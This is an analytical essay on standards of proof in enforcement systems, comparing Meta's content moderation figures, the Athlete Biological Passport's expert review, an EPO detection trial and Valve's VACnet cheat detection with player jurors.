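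### What happened to harmful content

Meta tracks harmful content by its *prevalence*, the estimated share of all views that goes to rule-breaking posts. It reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation after the change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception in every report.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
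|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | increased | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

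The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half, but Meta attributes much of the largest rise to changes in labelling. The entry for the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence of the tradeoff, because Meta had good reason to present its new policy as harmless but wrote that its changes to reduce mistakes had raised prevalence. It then took further measures to limit the increase.

Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta blamed on a spike in sharing in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* put more emphasis on the two increases and said Meta presented the overall result as a victory. Both accounts use the same numbers, and the increases are small in absolute terms. A rise from 0.065% to 0.09% of views is 25 more views of violent content per 100,000.

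Prevalence depends on how many violating posts people publish, how quickly Meta removes them and how widely they spread before then, so it isn't a rate of missed violations. One violent video that goes viral can raise it even if Meta removes the same share of violations as before.

An outside test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an advocacy group against antisemitism, gives a much worse impression. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), ADL researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 11 accounts and eight posts, or 7.5% of the total. The ADL chose and judged the items itself, so some may not have broken Meta's rules. In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. Changing the threshold would not help in those cases, because nobody had examined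 the evidence.

### Why the effect of the threshold can't be isolated

Meta changed its rules at the same time as its thresholds. It relaxed its policies on hate speech, ended its fact-checking programme and began testing Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. It also began waiting for a report before acting on milder violations, and turned off some classifiers. Any of these changes could reduce mistakes or let more harmful posts through.

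Changing a rule can improve precision even if every classifier and cut-off stays the same. For example, if 150 of 1,000 removals are wrongful, precision is 85%. If one vague rule accounts for 400 of those removals and 100 of the mistakes, abolishing it leaves 600 removals and 50 mistakes. That cuts mistakes by two thirds and raises precision to 92%, while the standard of proof for the remaining rules stays the same.

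Social Media Today objected that Meta's systems could detect and remove more harmful posts, but that Meta now lets them through and presents the result as progress. A higher threshold does let through harmful posts that the systems could catch, but whether raising it was a bad decision depends on how many of the spared posts were harmless.

The measurements changed as well. If new labelling practices applied to both precision and prevalence samples, they affected both measures, and Meta announced that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence in its reports from the first half of 2026. By then, it was also replacing parts of the enforcement system. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), citing The Guardian, describes a rollout of more advanced AI moderation in March 2026 alongside deep staff cuts. Employees warned that the tools handled nuance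 badly, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in tests its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and caught 10% more violations.

If Meta's figures are right, the newer systems reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold can't do. Consistent with this, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Average precision across all its rules stayed around 91%. But Meta ran the tests itself, and the new systems could do worse in some languages without this being visible in an average.

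The group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more wrongful sanctions, more people reporting takedowns to the group, or more accounts breaking rules.

Meta could measure the effect of raising a threshold much more directly by sampling posts that score between the old threshold and the new one, since those are the only posts it would handle differently. If 600 out of 1,000 of them broke the rules, judged by one fixed set of rules, the change would spare 400 harmless posts and miss 600 violations. It would be worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed violation. This comparison would still leave out how far enforcement deters violations and discourages people from posting harmless content. To measure those effects, Meta would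 have to apply different thresholds to randomly chosen groups of users and see how their posts change.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping organisations publish their first cut-off, but they don't punish athletes on it alone. The Athlete Biological Passport, introduced in 2009, tracks substances in an athlete's blood and urine over time to detect changes that doping would cause. According to the International Testing Agency's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026), one module is used to detect blood manipulation, such as transfusions or the hormone EPO, another steroids, and a third growth hormone.

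A statistical model predicts the range in which each athlete's next value should fall if nothing unusual is happening. As samples accumulate, the range depends more on the athlete's own record and less on the population. This protects an athlete whose blood values are naturally high, and makes it harder for one with naturally low values to use doping to reach the average. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* lists confounding factors as one of the method's main limitations. To reduce them, athletes have to wait an hour after exercise before giving a sample, and for the blood module they should fill in a form about altitude, extreme conditions and recent medical procedures.

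The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)*, which sets the rules for handling cases, flags values outside a 99% range. Normal variation would produce such a value at most 1 time in 100. The standard thus treats the presumption of innocence as a null hypothesis, with a 1% error rate for each result. If results were independent, a clean athlete who gave 20 samples would have about an 18% chance of at least one flag.

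A flag therefore only opens a review. An expert who doesn't know the athlete's name examines the passport and classifies it as "Normal", "Suspicious", "Likely doping" or "Likely medical condition". A verdict of "Suspicious" leads to more testing. If the verdict is "Likely doping", two more experts judge the same data without knowing what the first one decided. All three must agree on the same version of the record before the case can proceed.

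The panel then studies a full file and signs a joint report. If the panel is still unanimous, the athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation, which goes back to the same experts. They must agree again before the organisation brings a charge. A mandatory provisional suspension begins with that charge, before any hearing.

Requiring unanimity raises the standard of proof, but how much depends on how independent the experts' errors are. If each expert would choose "Likely doping" for 10% of flagged clean passports and 90% of doped ones, three experts with independent errors would all choose it for 0.1% of the clean passports and 73% of the doped ones. In practice, the experts look at the same blood values, so an unusual medical condition could mislead all three. Hiding their opinions from each other stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't prevent this kind of shared error.

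An expert may choose "Likely doping" if doping is "highly likely" and a normal or medical cause "unlikely", or if doping is "likely" and such a cause "highly unlikely". A comment in the standard explains that the opinion ultimately depends on a likelihood ratio, although these terms read like probabilities of guilt. The same verdict therefore implies a lower probability of guilt where fewer athletes dope.

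Experts can review an athlete's passport without a statistical flag, for instance after a tip. They must then meet a stricter standard of proof, finding doping highly likely and an innocent explanation highly unlikely. The 2023 version was apparently stricter still. The deleted text in WADA's published marked-up comparison required the panel to find "no reasonably conceivable hypothesis" under which the passport resulted from normal physiology.

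Under the 2027 version, sequences of results with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring under normal variation will also no longer go automatically to an expert. The staff who manage the passports will first assess them and decide whether an expert should see them.

After an acquittal, the athlete starts a new passport under a new number, and experts learn about the previous one only if they again agree unanimously on "Likely doping". This keeps experts from treating the earlier, failed accusation as evidence of guilt.

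Under the anti-doping rules described by the Canadian organisation CCES (2025) in its consultation on the 2027 code, a ban for the more serious class of substances lasts four years unless athletes prove that they didn't use the substance intentionally. For substances that people are more likely to take for reasons other than improving performance, the ban is two years unless the anti-doping organisation proves intent. The type of substance therefore determines who bears the burden of proof on intent. CCES noted that the 2027 code proposed a new penalty regime.

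### What tests of doping detection have found

*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 violations established through the passport since its introduction. That count doesn't show how many dopers the passport misses. To measure this, researchers need athletes whose doping status they already know.

Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, gave 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. Two evaluators from a laboratory that manages athletes' biological passports then judged the blood records without knowing who had received EPO. They correctly identified 21 of the 23 cyclists on EPO (91.3%).

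This probably overstates how many dopers would be banned. The researchers counted "suspicious" records as detections, but a real athlete with such a record would only face more tests. They also had to build an imitation of WADA's model because the official software wasn't available to them. The trial had 24 cyclists on placebo, too few to check a false positive rate as low as 1%, because even with no false alarms the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

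The benefit of confirmation is clearer in the trial's urine tests. The main test caught 63.8% of the samples from cyclists on EPO and wrongly flagged seven (4.3%) of the placebo samples. The laboratory then repeated the test on 14 samples, including those seven, without knowing which were the false positives. It cleared all seven and confirmed every true positive in the batch. Precision rose from 93.1% to 100%, with no loss of detection.

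Half of the cyclists in the trial were on EPO, so even an unconfirmed flag was usually right, but it wouldn't be in ordinary testing. If 1% of samples contained EPO, only 13% of this test's flags would be correct. Between 2012 and 2017, laboratories tested 200,451 urine samples for EPO and similar substances and reported 305 positive findings. At a false alarm rate of 4.3%, that many clean samples would have produced about 8,600 false accusations.

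The second test used the same method as the first, and it worked because the errors didn't recur. Running a verifier twice likewise helps only if its mistakes are partly random. A language model that misreads a rule would probably misread it again.

### Player jurors in Counter-Strike

In Valve's Overwatch system for the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, experienced players watched recordings of suspected cheaters and voted on whether to convict them. A conviction could lead to a ban. At first the cases came from players' reports. Valve then trained a neural network, VACnet, on the verdicts and used it to submit cases as well.

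VACnet ran on data from Valve's servers and needed no software on players' computers, according to a summary of a talk by Valve's John McDonald (2018). Valve retrained it regularly so that it could detect new cheats within hours. According to the summary, certain types of cheat became a hundred times rarer, but there is no explanation of whether this was due to the detector's accuracy, its speed or deterrence.

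The sources do not give the score at which VACnet submitted a case, but they do give conviction rates. In PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, McDonald said that jurors convicted in 80 to 95% of VACnet's cases. Harvard D3's essay *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*, citing Valve's blog, gives a conviction rate of 15 to 30% for cases based on players' reports, with a very low rate of false convictions.

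Jurors may have missed some cheaters, so a conviction rate of 80% doesn't mean that VACnet was wrong in a fifth of its cases. The rate also doesn't measure how many cheaters VACnet never submitted, so a detector that reported only the most blatant ones would have a very high conviction rate.

Better referrals also make the same jurors' verdicts more reliable, even if their standard of proof doesn't change, because a smaller share of the accused are innocent. If jurors convict 95% of cheats and 1% of innocent players, a conviction rate of 15% implies that about 15% of the accused were cheating and 5.7% of convictions are wrongful. At a conviction rate of 80%, about 84% of the accused were cheating and 0.2% of convictions are wrongful.

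This gain could disappear if jurors began to trust the detector. Jurors who know that nine in ten cases end in conviction might watch less carefully, or convict on weaker evidence because the accused is probably guilty. VACnet would then train on their verdicts. Valve kept accepting players' reports alongside the detector's, and McDonald argued that this let VACnet learn about new cheats as jurors discovered them. Players' reports also give VACnet some training examples that it didn't flag.

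Kotaku Australia reported that a British teenager, inspired by McDonald's talk, built a neural network called HestiaNet that reviewed Overwatch cases through the teenager's account and submitted verdicts to Valve. If a network like this had learned to reproduce VACnet's classifications, its verdicts would provide little independent confirmation. An operator that relies on people to check a learned detector therefore needs a way to verify that the reviewers are human.

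### Comparing the cut-offs

The table sets these systems beside the research systems from earlier sections. Few of the numbers measure the same thing.

| System | Cut-off or published figure | What it measures | Who confirms the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry game | 0.57 | probability of guilt at which punishing breaks even | the simulation, without error |
| Classifier Norm Model | 0.5 | classifier score, probably not an accurate probability | nobody besides the agent's own classifier |
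| Fishery | *q* = 0.1, α = 0.05 | error rate for cooperators at one moment, before an adjustment for leniency | nobody |
| Ye and Steinhardt's simulations | verifier score of 1 | a verdict of "clear violation", with no stated probability | a small language model |
| Meta, mid-2026 | cut-offs not given; 91–92% of removals correct | average probability of guilt among removed posts | Meta's labellers, on a sample, after removal |
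| Biological passport, first flag | outside the 99% range | error rate of 1% per result for clean athletes | an expert |
| Biological passport, charge | three verdicts of "Likely doping" | verbal judgement based on a likelihood ratio | the same experts after the athlete's reply, then a hearing if the athlete contests the charge |
| Valve's VACnet | cut-off not given; jurors convict in 80–95% of cases | share of referrals confirmed | player jurors |

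Only the berry game's 0.57 is strictly a standard of proof, meaning the minimum probability of guilt required for punishment. Meta's 91% is the average probability of guilt across its removals, so the weakest case that leads to a removal can fall far below it. If four fifths of Meta's removals had a 0.99 probability of guilt and the rest had 0.59, the average would be 0.91, but the cut-off would be barely above the berry game's.

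The figures for Fishery and the passport's first flag are the rates at which innocent parties are wrongly flagged, so comparing them with 0.57 also requires a base rate and a detection rate. If the passport flag caught half of all dopers, its likelihood ratio would be 50, and the posterior would reach 0.57 if 2.6% of the athletes tested were doping. If the Fishery threshold caught 90% of defectors and wrongly caught 10% of cooperators, its likelihood ratio would be 9, and 13% of partners would have to be defectors to reach the same posterior.

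Treating a false positive rate as equivalent to the share of penalties that are wrongful can reverse the ranking of two systems. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. Nearly all posts are harmless, so its false positive rate was also roughly 0.1% or less, about a tenth or less of the rate at which a passport result wrongly flags a clean athlete. Yet about one in ten of its removals was wrongful. A 1% error rate can be acceptable at the first stage of a doping case because three experts review the flag before a ban, while an automated removal may take effect before any person has seen the post.

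The verbal verdicts can't be placed on either scale without an experiment, because a verifier's "clear violation" or an expert's "Likely doping" might correspond to a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. The trial with the cyclists suggests testing the verifier on cases with known answers to measure its error rates. Combining these with a realistic base rate gives a probability of guilt.
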